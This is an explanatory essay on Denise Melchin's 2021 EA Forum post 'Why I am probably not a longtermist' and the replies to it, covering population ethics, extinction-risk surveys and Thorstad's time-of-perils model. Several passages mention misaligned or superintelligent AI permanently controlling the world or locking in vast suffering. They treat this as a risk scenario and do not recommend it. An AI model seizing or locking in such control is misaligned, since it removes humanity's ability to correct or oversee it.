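# How EA Forum readers responded to Denise Melchin's "Why I am probably not a longtermist"

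## The post of September 2021 and what it invited readers to dispute

Denise Melchin posted *Why I am probably not a longtermist* on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion board, on 23 September 2021. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Many of them had come to accept longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Melchin explained why she did not and what might change her mind, and readers discussed both in the comments.

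Melchin wrote as an insider. *My mistakes on the path to impact* (2020), which won a Forum Prize according to the discussion group EA Anywhere, describes how she joined the community in 2012 and volunteered for years before taking a job in the UK Civil Service. She was also one of the five people behind the Effective Altruism Meta Fund's July 2020 payout report, which recommended $838,000 of grants (Ding, Foster and colleagues, 2020).

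### Longtermism as its defenders argued it in 2021

The most developed defence was *The case for strong longtermism*, by Greaves and MacAskill (2021) of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. They argued for a more demanding view than the one just defined. Their claim concerns the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend charitable money or which career to choose. They hold that in those decisions, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future can start as soon as 100 years from now.

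The argument starts with an estimate of how many people are still to come. If humanity lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species, and ten billion people live in each century, the total is 100 trillion (10¹⁴). Settling space or creating conscious digital minds would make it far larger. Greaves and MacAskill use the expected number of future people, an average weighted by probability, so even a small chance of a huge future can greatly increase it. For example, a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years makes the expected total a hundred times larger. They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, but they also do the calculations with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, the figure for a humanity that stays on Earth.

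A large future matters to a decision only if the decision can affect it, and most effects of most actions plausibly fade. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis. They accept it for some decisions and answer it for others with the idea of a persistent state, a condition the world tends to stay in once there. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls back and forth until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one persistent state, and permanent control of the world by an artificial superintelligence, or by a dictator who hands power to one, is another. An action that changes the odds of reaching a good persistent state rather than a bad one has an effect that does not fade.

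The remaining question is cost-effectiveness. Greaves and MacAskill treat malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, as roughly the best near-term use of money, and compare them with three longtermist options. The table gives expected lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100 spent.

| Use of $100 | If 10¹⁴ people are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
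| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the smallest estimate, only AI safety beats bednets, and its figure has the least data behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for it. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. For readers who distrust all of these numbers, they add that even if nothing available today beats bednets, funding research or investing the money until a good opportunity appears might still do so.

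### Whose absence counts as a loss

The sums in the table count it as a loss when people never come to exist, and much of the later argument under Melchin's post was about whether it is one. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains. If a couple have a child who will be happy, and nobody else is affected, the world has improved. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. If the couple decide not to have the child, nothing has gone wrong, because nobody exists who has missed out. Many people are also drawn to the asymmetry, the view that there is moral reason not to create a child who would live in agony but no comparable reason to create a happy one.

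These views have different implications for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a world dictatorship that never ended, even with billions of people living under it. S-risk is a separate term for a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Greaves and MacAskill concede that on a person-affecting view early extinction may be, in itself, no worse than neutral. On that view, their case has to rest on AI, because in their AI scenarios a large population exists either way and only how well it lives is uncertain.

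In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill acknowledge three weak points in their argument: the cost-effectiveness numbers, "cluelessness" (the worry that nobody can tell what their actions will do in the very long run) and "fanaticism". An example of fanaticism is choosing a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion lives over saving a thousand for certain. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save nobody. They reply that society's odds are much better than that, with each $1 billion spent on AI safety having about a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. They admit that the case is less clear for a single donor, whose $10,000 might buy one chance in ten billion.

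### The critics already in the field

Criticism of this reasoning had been circulating for most of a year. In late 2020 Vaden Masrani objected that the 2019 version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper set invented probabilities beside GiveWell's measured ones as if the two were the same kind of number. (GiveWell is a research group that recommends charities on evidence of their effects.) Masrani also argued that an expected value over all possible futures is undefined. Greaves and MacAskill published their revision on 14 June 2021, according to *The case for strong longtermism June 2021 update*, and the Global Priorities Institute (2021) told Forum readers in August that the revision used a new definition of the thesis. Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, was far more hostile. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), published in the magazine Current Affairs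 in July, Torres described a "secular religion" that serves the preferences of elites. Torres also accused the community of having little tolerance for dissenters, but this did not match the experience of the Forum member who shared the piece in *Phil Torres’ article*.

Melchin's tone has little in common with either. She names Alexander Berger as an ally. He was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funded both longtermist and neartermist work. Neartermist work, such as that of global health charities, is chosen for its effects on beings alive now or soon. Berger disliked the label and preferred "global health and wellbeing". In July 2021, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the movement, published a long interview with him, *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). Berger was sympathetic to the idea that most of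 what matters morally lies in the far future, but he doubted that this should steer what people do, because our ability to reason about that future and influence it may be quite limited.

Berger's case for near-term work was mostly practical. Funders of bednets or of campaigns against battery cages can see what works and do more of it, while someone trying to lower existential risk never observes the risk itself. He said Open Philanthropy's own longtermist team was spending well under its budget because it did not know where to put the money. He was even more sceptical of vague longtermist aims such as improving society's judgement, and suspected that making people healthier and richer might do as much for the long run. But he did not want to talk anyone out of longtermism, which he thought should be far more popular than it was. Melchin's post begins with values, whereas Berger thought the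 disagreement was much more about how to reason under uncertainty.

### Good rather than long or big

Melchin cares about passing on the world in a good state and about people's wellbeing whenever they live. She places less value than a total utilitarian does on creating happy people who would not otherwise exist. She still gives it some value, so she does not hold a strict person-affecting view or the full asymmetry, but she values preventing misery much more. She is therefore not greatly troubled by the prospect of humanity never spreading to the stars, and extinction troubles her mainly because of what it would do to people alive at the time.

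Longtermists often write as if humanity were wonderful and should therefore last, and Melchin finds this hard to square with genocide, mass hunger, slavery and the billions of animals in factory farms. She rejects the reply that people are lazy rather than evil and will get round to these problems. She wants people to be good as well as to live good lives, and most people with money to spare do not give much of it away even when they know where it would help. Even allowing for honest disagreement and for people who have other good causes to attend to, she finds too much left undone. This also weakens her concern for future people, whom she would weigh equally only if they deserve it as much as people do today. She adds that if humans really were so great, the risks to the future would solve themselves. This last inference is hasty, since a very decent civilisation could still fail to spot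 an asteroid.

Melchin is also unsure that the future will be better than the present. She grants that extreme poverty has fallen and that people live longer, but she suspects that seeing history as progress depends on an unusual set of values. Using the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's scheme of moral foundations, she argues that most of the gains concern care and harm, and that people who put more weight on loyalty or sanctity may see decline. People who give great weight to farmed animals may also see decline. She thinks some good trends go too far. In her view, hedonism and individualism have been forces for good but have now gone about as far as they should, or further. Some longtermists also look forward to futures she considers worthless, such as a "hedonium shockwave", in which matter across the universe is turned into whatever produces the most pleasure. She says this puts her off,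 but she does not count it as an argument.

### How long, and how far anyone can reach

Melchin does not see how civilisation could last for a very long time without at least a soft totalitarianism, which would make the future worse. She also describes feeling whiplash, because people who work on existential risk had spent years persuading her that the risk is high, yet a vast future requires existential security, a state in which the risk is low and stays low. If the chance of catastrophe stayed at 10% per century, humanity could expect about ten more centuries, far fewer than the ten thousand used in even the smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates.

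One argument for expecting a long future uses the Lindy rule, which says that the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. Self-propagating systems have existed for billions of years, so they may last billions more. Melchin answers that the relevant thing is a morally worthwhile human civilisation, which has existed for only a short time. She also distrusts rough expected-value estimates, because when she has acted on them in the past, the predicted value has not materialised. Relying on a tiny probability of a gigantic civilisation seems to her similar to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a minuscule chance that he is honest seems to justify handing over your wallet.

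Melchin's practical conclusion depends on how far people can influence the future. She is unconvinced that anyone can reliably do good that lasts beyond about 100 years, "maybe within a factor of 3" (roughly 30 to 300 years). Her one exception is lock-in, by which she means anything humanity can never escape from, including extinction and permanent collapse. She avoids the term "existential risk" here because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition also covers a failure to reach a transhumanist future, which she does not mind. She would be disappointed if humanity watched Netflix all day for ever, but she would prefer that to a world in which people routinely starve. She therefore wants to prevent only lock-ins that are about as bad as the present or worse. If nobody can prevent or shape such a lock-in in the next few decades, she concludes, neartermist work is best.

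### What would change her mind

Melchin organised the post by crux, meaning a belief that would change her conclusion if it changed, and ended each part with a passage headed "What would convince me otherwise". This gave readers specific points to dispute. She had not investigated most of the cruxes thoroughly, hence the "probably" in the title. She would change her mind about population size if most people in the world turned out, on reflection, to care about having many more humans. She would give more weight to how many different groups felt that way than to how many people did, so as not to reward one group for having more children than the rest, and would give extra weight to those who suffer most. A good argument for moral realism (the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks) would also change her mind, if it came with a case that utilitarianism is the correct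 theory. So would everyone suddenly living as well as she does, though no commenter could bring that about.

Melchin's other requests were easier to meet. As evidence of human decency, she asked for information campaigns that had changed behaviour on a large scale, or signs that people in other places and times took their moral obligations more seriously. She also wanted solid arguments for how humanity could reach existential security, which would support the claim that the future will be long, and examples of people who had intentionally influenced the world more than a few hundred years into the future.

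A disclaimer near the top of the post also shaped the replies. Melchin says that the post concerns a worldview and does not rank causes, and that causes associated with longtermism may deserve support on other grounds. For example, someone can reject everything in Greaves and MacAskill's table and still work on pandemics because pandemics kill people who are alive now. A reader who replied only that AI or biosecurity matters anyway would therefore not have challenged her position. The distinction between a worldview and a ranking of causes is hard to maintain, though, because she ends with a claim about priorities, recommending neartermist work if no lock-in can be prevented or shaped.

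It also leaves her closer to the philosophers than her title suggests. A lock-in is nearly the same as what Greaves and MacAskill call a persistent state, and they too rest their case on such states rather than on ordinary effects that somehow last. She differs from them here partly because her values make fewer lock-ins worth preventing, and partly because she had not yet looked into how likely the bad ones are and whether anyone can do something about them soon. She admitted that it might be premature to draw conclusions before investigating this, which she planned to do. If what she found went against her, she could imagine calling herself a longtermist "when pushed", though she still expected to feel culturally out of place among other longtermists.

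## The thread on values: happy lives, humanity's worth and the badness of extinction

The comments on *Why I am probably not a longtermist* open with a long reply that takes Melchin's points one at a time. The commenter questions some of her values, but mostly argues that longtermism does not need the values she rejects. Most later commenters who discussed her moral claims did the same, and hardly anyone defended the total view. One commenter described themselves as probably a negative utilitarian, someone who puts reducing suffering first, but still reached a very different conclusion about longtermism from hers.

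### Longtermism without the total view

The first commenter began with moral realism, which Melchin had listed among the things that could help change her mind. The commenter argued that if there are no moral facts, neither longtermism nor neartermism is true, so anti-realism cannot count against only one of them. That is right, but Melchin had not used anti-realism that way. She started from what she values, including what other people want for humanity, and she can care about that whether or not moral facts exist.

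The commenter also read her as holding a person-affecting view, and said that such views are hard to define and have many counter-intuitive implications. A standard example is a woman who can conceive now and have a child with a painful illness, or wait two months and have a different, healthy child. Waiting seems clearly better, but if the sick child's life would still be worth living, a strict person-affecting view implies that waiting is better for nobody. Melchin can avoid this problem because she gives some value to creating happy people. The commenter's stronger complaint was that she relied on what she found appealing without going through the arguments. Melchin, writing later as D_M_x in *All of D_M_x's Comments + Replies*, said she had meant only to explore her personal disagreements briefly, and that a strong case against longtermism would have to argue from different value systems.

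The same commenter then pointed out, citing Greaves and MacAskill, that many moral theories besides the total view imply longtermism. Someone who sees no gain in creating happy people can still care how well people live in the year 2500, if there will be people then. The commenter added two arguments about the quality of the future:

- The future could be no better than today and still be extremely good, in which case preventing extinction would have astronomical expected value.
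- The future could be bad on average and still vary so much that changing its course matters enormously. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth +100 or −120. The average is −10, but moving one percentage point of probability from the bad outcome to the good one gains 2.2.

The first argument depends on something close to the total view, because nearly all of the value is in lives that would otherwise never happen. Melchin discounts those lives. The second argument doesn't depend on the total view, but it does require that someone can change the probabilities, which she doubted except for lock-ins.

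Her discount alone may also not be enough to resist the calculation. If she gave creating a happy life a thousandth of the weight of saving one, $100 of pandemic preparedness would be worth 0.2 lives instead of 200 on Greaves and MacAskill's figures for 10¹⁸ future people. That is still eight times as much as bednets. With only 10¹⁴ future people, bednets do more good even without a discount. She therefore also needs her doubts about how long the future will be, or her distrust of rough expected-value estimates.

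### If humanity is not wonderful

Some commenters defended humanity. One argued that people are cognitively limited rather than lazy, able to hold only five to nine pieces of information in mind at once. Companies and civil services help, the commenter said, but they are rigid and have blind spots. Another asked what humanity was supposed to be worse than, given how cruel nature is, and found it ironic that people in rich countries think so little of humanity while living off their ancestors' labour. The negative utilitarian thought humanity was neither inherently awesome nor inherently bad, and quoted the philosopher Derek Parfit: "Life can be wonderful as well as terrible."

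Limited attention does not explain Melchin's examples well, since she chose people who had already heard of GiveWell's charities or of conditions on factory farms and carried on as before. The question about comparison is a better objection, but she has an answer, which is that she compares what people do with what they could easily do. Nobody in the thread gave the evidence of human decency she had asked for.

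Other commenters accepted Melchin's low opinion of humanity and argued that it should make her more of a longtermist. The opening commenter said that Melchin was attacking only the kind of longtermism that concentrates on survival, and that if humanity is not wonderful, improving its values and reducing s-risks both look like good bets. A commenter who agreed with nearly all of the post argued that the future might be big and long whatever anyone wants. Most of the lives that people today can affect would then be in that future, and the worse those lives are likely to be, the more there is to prevent. This reasoning differs from that of many longtermists, who think the future should be big and long because that would create the most value. The commenter thought the remaining disagreement with Melchin might be semantic.

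They also guessed that leaders in effective altruism say too little about s-risks because extinction is easier to talk about. Anyone can picture an asteroid, whereas an AI that keeps humanity in an "intergalactic torture chamber" sounds bizarre. Another commenter replied that s-risks need not be so exotic, since a small share of suffering in a large enough future would count. For example, if one in a million people lived in agony in a future of 10²⁴ people, 10¹⁸ people would be in agony.

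The commenter who made the guess also listed more extreme positions that views like Melchin's could lead to. The mildest was that s-risks matter more than extinction, and the most extreme was that humanity does so much harm that people should welcome extinction. They stressed that she had claimed none of these, and they thought some were far too strong.

A third commenter summarised Melchin as having "person-affecting tendencies", which left her unconcerned about reducing extinction risks, and as being "suffering-focused". They accepted these as her personal values and inferred that s-risks were the only existential risks she was likely to care about. They then asked why she was not interested in AI alignment, since a misaligned AI could lock in vast suffering. Melchin thanked them and corrected parts of the summary. The commenter blamed the errors on their own sloppiness but said the corrections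 did not change anything else they had written.

Going by the post, the inference was too narrow. Melchin would also want to prevent a permanent collapse that left a few million people scraping by for as long as the species lasted, even though that would not be suffering on an astronomical scale.

The s-risk argument shows that a bleak view of humanity is no reason to ignore the far future. Melchin had partly allowed for this with her exception for bad lock-ins. She was unsure whether anyone could do something about them soon, and the commenters who raised s-risks said much more about how bad such an outcome would be than about what to do. She told one of them that she would respond on s-risks elsewhere. She then went into labour while writing replies and warned readers that the rest would come slowly. In a later comment, D_M_x thanked an author for writing about s-risks and said she had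 wanted to learn about their practical implications for a while but "never quite knew where to start".

### What an empty future would lack

Melchin said she wants other people's considered values to count as well as her own. In response, one commenter argued that without a long, flourishing future, many things that people value besides happiness would go unfulfilled for a very long time, including freedom, love, art, the discovery of truth and the continuation of what our ancestors began. They also suggested that the people who suffer most, whose values Melchin wants to weigh more heavily, will probably belong to future generations. This last point supports preventing future suffering, but not making the future bigger.

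The same commenter was unsure whether Melchin gave happiness any real weight against suffering. She replied that she "absolutely" values positive experiences, more so when they make existing people happy "but also somewhat for creating happy people". She thought she gave this only "a bit less" priority, relative to avoiding misery, than the longtermists around her did. That sounds milder than the post, which calls creating happy people "much less valuable" than keeping people out of misery. She added that suffering is not the only bad thing, since a life or a world can also be meaningless, and that in Haidt's scheme suffering concerns only the foundation of care and harm.

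The commenter answered that the other foundations may also give reasons to care about the long term. For example, extinction could betray our traditions, and a long, empty future seems very meaningless. They thought this might support only a weaker longtermism, in which the long term is one major concern among others. Another reader said that a conservative wish to preserve many kinds of value was a major reason they were a longtermist.

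Another commenter objected that most of these values matter only if people exist. It is good for people to be free, they argued, but it would be silly to create more people just to have more freedom. They also argued that in an empty future everyone has full freedom and nobody suffers. The reply was that the claim about freedom is only trivially true, since it is equally true that everyone in an empty future is oppressed, but that an empty future really does contain no suffering. Both sides agreed that an empty future would be better than some inhabited ones. The commenter who had made the list removed freedom from it but kept love. They thought many people would not mind whether a loving world had more people in it, but would be sad if there were no love at all.

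Preferences raised the same problem. One commenter felt uneasy that Melchin seemed to give little weight to the preferences of future people who might be content to watch Netflix all day. They compared this to parenting, where parents guide their children but also leave room for choices they would not make themselves. Another commenter replied that a preference matters only once someone has it, and that giving someone a new craving just to satisfy it does them no favour. The first commenter accepted this but said it affects only the case for preventing extinction. If people will exist anyway, they argued, those people will almost certainly care about their own welfare, and work done today could improve it.

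### A good life, a flourishing life or no life

The commenter who had defended love and truth then argued that creating people can be good in itself. A flourishing life is better than a mediocre one, so if a mediocre life is exactly as good as never existing, a flourishing life is better than never existing. The argument relies on transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The commenter said that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject transitivity or deny that any life is better than neutral.

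Others suggested ways around the problem, each with a drawback. One commenter said that some philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, do give up transitivity, which the first commenter could not imagine doing. Another option, which follows Christine Korsgaard, is that one thing can be better than another only if it is better *for* someone. On this view, comparing a mediocre life with no life makes no sense, because nobody is worse off for never existing. But this seems to imply that creating a tortured life is neutral too. The commenter who raised the option was not sure how to avoid that, and suggested that there might be a separate rule against creating such lives. A third option is to treat existing and not existing as incomparable, but then there is no straightforward way to compare worlds with different numbers of people.

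The asymmetry is another answer, and one commenter explained which choices it allows. Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child, and nobody else is affected. They may be able to have a child with a good life, a different child with a flourishing life, or no child. The table includes the total view for comparison.

| View | Options: good life or no life | Options: good life, flourishing life or no life |
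|---|---|---|
| Total view | The good life is best | The flourishing life is best |
| Asymmetry, narrow version | Either is permissible | All three are permissible |
| Asymmetry, wide version | Either is permissible | The flourishing life or no life is permissible, but the good life is not |

On the narrow version, the child with the good life has no complaint, because the flourishing child would have been someone else. On the wide version, a couple who are going to have a child should have the one who will live better, which also gives the expected answer about the woman who could wait two months. But then having the child with the good life is permissible when the only alternative is no child, and wrong when the couple could also have the flourishing child. This conflicts with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the choice between two options should not depend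 on what else is available. Someone could keep the asymmetry, transitivity and this principle by ranking no life at least as high as a flourishing one, and both above a merely good one. That is a form of antinatalism, the view that having children is generally wrong, and the commenters agreed that few people hold it.

Melchin gives happy lives some positive value, so she does not need any of these ways out. She can rank the flourishing life first, the good life second and no life last, as a total utilitarian would. She differs from a total utilitarian over how much this ranking matters when other people are in misery. For readers with similar views, another commenter recommended Teruji Thomas's paper *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, especially its sixth section, and suggested watching his talk first because the paper gets technical.

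### How bad the public thinks extinction would be

The commenters also argued about what most people believe, which Melchin had said could change her mind. Their main evidence was *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019). In a first survey of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. The researchers then used a thought experiment of Parfit's to test whether people find it *uniquely* bad. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Anyone who chose the latter thought that the end of humanity would be a larger loss than the deaths of most people alive.

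The researchers gave other participants altered versions of the question. The table shows how many of the 1,251 British and 855 American participants chose the second step, leaving out those who ranked the outcomes differently.

| Version of the question | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
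| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long term. They also surveyed people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, and 24 of the 28 who answered the unprompted question found extinction uniquely bad.

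One commenter used the unprompted result to argue that most people would not give preventing extinction astronomical weight. The commenter who had defended love and truth pointed to the higher figures, since Melchin had asked about people's values on reflection. The first commenter replied that the utopia version assumes a future that may never come, and that a reminder alone persuaded only about half of the British participants and fewer than 40% of the Americans. The second thought half was more than enough to show that a wide variety of groups see extinction as bad, but weakened their original claim to say that extinction would be very bad on a significant fraction of non-utilitarian views, especially if the future looks fairly good.

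That weaker claim fits the data. The majority view among participants who didn't see the reminder is close to Melchin's, since she too is troubled by extinction mainly because of the people it would kill. The reminder is also a limited test of reflection, because participants were told that humanity could have a long future but weren't asked to consider that it might be bad. The 50% figure excludes everyone who ranked the outcomes differently. Of all 248 British participants who saw the reminder, 97 (39%) said that extinction was uniquely bad.

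Another claim in the thread, that most people value creating happy people quite a bit, has less support. When Schubert and colleagues asked their first American sample whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint. MacAskill has cited a different survey in which people were as positive about creating a happy person as negative about creating an unhappy one. *Critique of MacAskill's Is It Good to Make Happy People* responds that this seems accurate only for the answers to one question.

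More recent surveys give some support to the commenters who considered more than happiness. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 66% to 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, our failure to protect future generations as duty requires, and the pain of those who die. But when Americans ranked eight social issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

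## The thread on prediction and risk: how long the future is, whether it can be steered, and the near-term case

Melchin had asked for solid arguments that humanity could reach existential security. The opening commenter offered one, drawing on conversations with Carl Shulman, Toby Ord and other researchers. It depends on the difference between state risks, which last as long as the world stays in some condition (like the danger of living beside a volcano), and transition risks, which end when a change is complete (like the danger of crossing a busy road). The commenter thought that AI and engineered pandemics pose transition risks, because the coordination problems behind them are so hard that "once they are solved, they stay solved".

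The commenter argued that to make advanced AI safe, people would have to keep relations among AI systems stable through what would be, for those systems, millions of years of strategic dealings. A civilisation that could do that would have solved its other coordination problems too. Digital minds would be almost free of biological risk, and settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth. If technological progress eventually slowed, new dangers would also appear more slowly. The commenter concluded that if humanity survives the present dangerous period, the chance of an extremely long future is far above 10%, which is high enough to take seriously without resorting to Pascal's mugging. Another commenter cited Ord's guess of a one in two chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and fulfils its potential.

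Melchin replied to several people at once in a top-level comment. She wrote that existential security still seemed very hard to reach, especially since extinction risks had been rising in recent decades. Without it, she argued, the future population would be much smaller and would count for less in her decisions. She took extinction risks seriously, but called them "an argument against longtermism, not in favour of it".

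She also withdrew her emphasis on totalitarianism after one commenter suggested that automation might allow narrow, transparent and decentralised surveillance instead, and compared the phrase "soft totalitarianism" to "mild extremism". Melchin said the line about totalitarianism was not central to her view and that she should not have opened the section with it. She added that even a totalitarian world would be secure only if it stayed totalitarian permanently. She suspected that people who expected existential security were simply more optimistic about humanity than she was.

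One commenter did not see why a high risk of extinction should count against longtermism. They argued that the value of the best long-term future is the same whether that risk is 5%, 50% or 99.99%, and that the greater this value is, the more reason there is to reduce the risk. Melchin gave no visible answer.

### What a reduction in risk is worth

The commenter is right that the risk does not change V, but the value of reducing risk now also depends on whether humanity would survive later dangers. Thorstad (2022) worked this out in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* with a model Ord devised, and developed it further in *High risk, low reward*.

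Suppose the risk of extinction this century is 20%, every century of human life is equally valuable, and someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by two percentage points. If the risk is also 20% in every later century, survivors can expect five centuries in all, counting this one (1 ÷ 0.2). The cut is worth 0.02 × 5, or 0.1 of a century. If the risk instead falls to 0.1% after this century, survivors can expect 1,000 centuries, and the same cut is worth 20 centuries.

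The table shows the effect of a longer dangerous period. Thorstad's published figures start at two centuries, and the first row is calculated from his formula.

| Centuries at 20% risk | Value of the cut if risk then falls to 1% | If it falls to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 centuries | 20 centuries |
| 2 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left. A future that keeps improving changes this conclusion less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its distance from now, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as this one and the hundredth a hundred times as much,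 the cut is still worth only half a century at a constant 20% risk.

Melchin and the commenter were each right about a different case, but Melchin's reply did not distinguish the two. High risk weakens the argument for longtermism if the risk stays constant. Taking one percentage point off this century's risk then adds an expected 0.05 centuries to the future if the risk is 20% per century, and 0.5 if it is 2%. High risk this century strengthens the argument if the risk later falls to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then adds an expected 20 centuries if it starts at 20%, but only two if it starts at 2%.

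### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon. He considers three reasons it might and finds them all too weak: people may become wiser, richer societies may spend more on safety, and humanity may settle other planets. Settling Mars, for example, would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risk. An engineered virus or a hostile AI might well reach Mars too. But Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period, which was the opening commenter's main argument.

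Shulman replied to this kind of scepticism in September 2022. *Time of perils*, a Forum reference page, lists his reasons for expecting risk to approach zero within a few centuries. They include cheap detection of pathogens, aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI, and AI police that could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. The Forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* includes the same list and adds that longtermists do not need to be sure of any of this. If there is only a 10% chance that risk falls to 0.1% after this century, and it otherwise stays at 20%, Thorstad's cut in risk is worth about 2.1 centuries, some twenty times its value when risk is certain to stay high.

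Another commenter there objected to treating each century's chance of survival as independent of the centuries before it. If a sports team expected to win 30% of its games wins most of them, it was probably better than people thought rather than repeatedly lucky. In the same way, a civilisation that has survived 79 centuries probably faced a low risk all along, and so will probably survive the 80th.

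*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that if there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys humanity first, preventing a catastrophe is worth a hundredth of what it would be if safety were guaranteed. With 10⁵² possible future people, that is still enormous. A commenter replied that this is no longer the original argument, which needed only a dangerous technology and a large future. According to the commenter, longtermists now also need that technology, used well, to remove every other risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds it unclear whether transformative AI would lower or raise the risk of extinction from other causes.

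Thorstad answered such replies in Bio(un)ethical's *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, a podcast interview from February 2025. He said that longtermists respond to each objection by taking a few zeros off their estimates, and that all the objections together may leave those estimates too small to support their case. Someone who starts with 10⁵² people can remove many zeros before that happens, but Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, 10¹⁴, leaves room for only a few.

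Melchin cares about the size of a probability as well as the expected value. Shulman thinks humanity is more likely than not to reach a safe state, and if he is right, her worry about tiny probabilities does not apply to reaching that state. It applies fully to the calculation in *Contra Thorstad*, where lowering extinction risk by one part in 10²⁰ has great value.

### Influencing the future and choosing how

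Melchin asked for examples of lasting, intended influence. One commenter named Jewish and Christian institutions built to preserve a faith and keep peace among its members, the rebuilding of the Temple in Jerusalem, Chinese dynasties, several European monarchies and the US government. The commenter who leaned towards negative utilitarianism gave a looser list that included the wheel, gunpowder, the Quran and Shakespeare.

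Many items on the looser list had lasting effects that nobody planned. A user called Khorton made this point in reply, writing that everyone affects future generations but that this does not mean anyone can decide how. Khorton added that the Bible has had a massive influence, not all of it good, and that the apostle Paul could not have guessed how people would use his letters even two centuries after his death.

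The other commenter accepted that nobody can control the outcome but thought people could still steer. They recommended a lecture by Nick Bostrom that uses an analogy with chess. Players usually cannot calculate all the way to checkmate, so they look for signs that a position is strong, move towards it and then reassess. Bostrom suggested judging the state of the world by its technology, collaboration and wisdom. Khorton answered that this sounded much like wanting less suffering and measuring progress by how close humanity is to eradicating malaria, and that most longtermists Khorton had met did not talk that way. The commenter replied that not every measure works, and that we would learn nothing about suffering from counting paper clips, for example.

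Khorton's comparison is good because the method makes long-term work depend on near-term signs. Chess players know which signs to trust because they have seen how millions of games ended. But nobody has seen how a civilisation's choices turn out over thousands of years, so Bostrom's three signs are much less certain.

The institutions on the first list come closer to what Melchin asked for, since their founders wanted them to last. They show that such plans can succeed, but Melchin doubted that anyone can do it reliably. A list of survivors can't answer that doubt because it leaves out every dynasty and sect that planned for centuries and vanished. The commenter admitted that the successful plans were "obviously a minority" and did not know what distinguished them. Without that knowledge, someone founding an institution today cannot tell whether it will last.

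MacAskill gives a more recent version of the American example in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The founders wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have lasted in recognisable form for over 250 years. He thinks they could last far longer if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI then enforces institutions based on them. The founders' influence would become permanent only through a lock-in, and Melchin had already made an exception for lock-ins.

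### Lock-in and the questions left open

Several commenters thought this exception conceded most of the argument. The opening commenter said that longtermists mainly work on extinction, permanent collapse and the permanent lock-in of bad values by AI, so her exception covered what they were already doing. The commenter who had asked her about AI alignment thought such a lock-in could happen this century. They raised it again under her top-level reply, adding that a misaligned AI might want a very long time to pursue its goals, so the future could be very long even if humanity never reached existential security.

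AI counts as a lock-in risk under Melchin's own definition, because extinction would be a lock-in, and so would a permanent AI regime that leaves people no better off than they are now.

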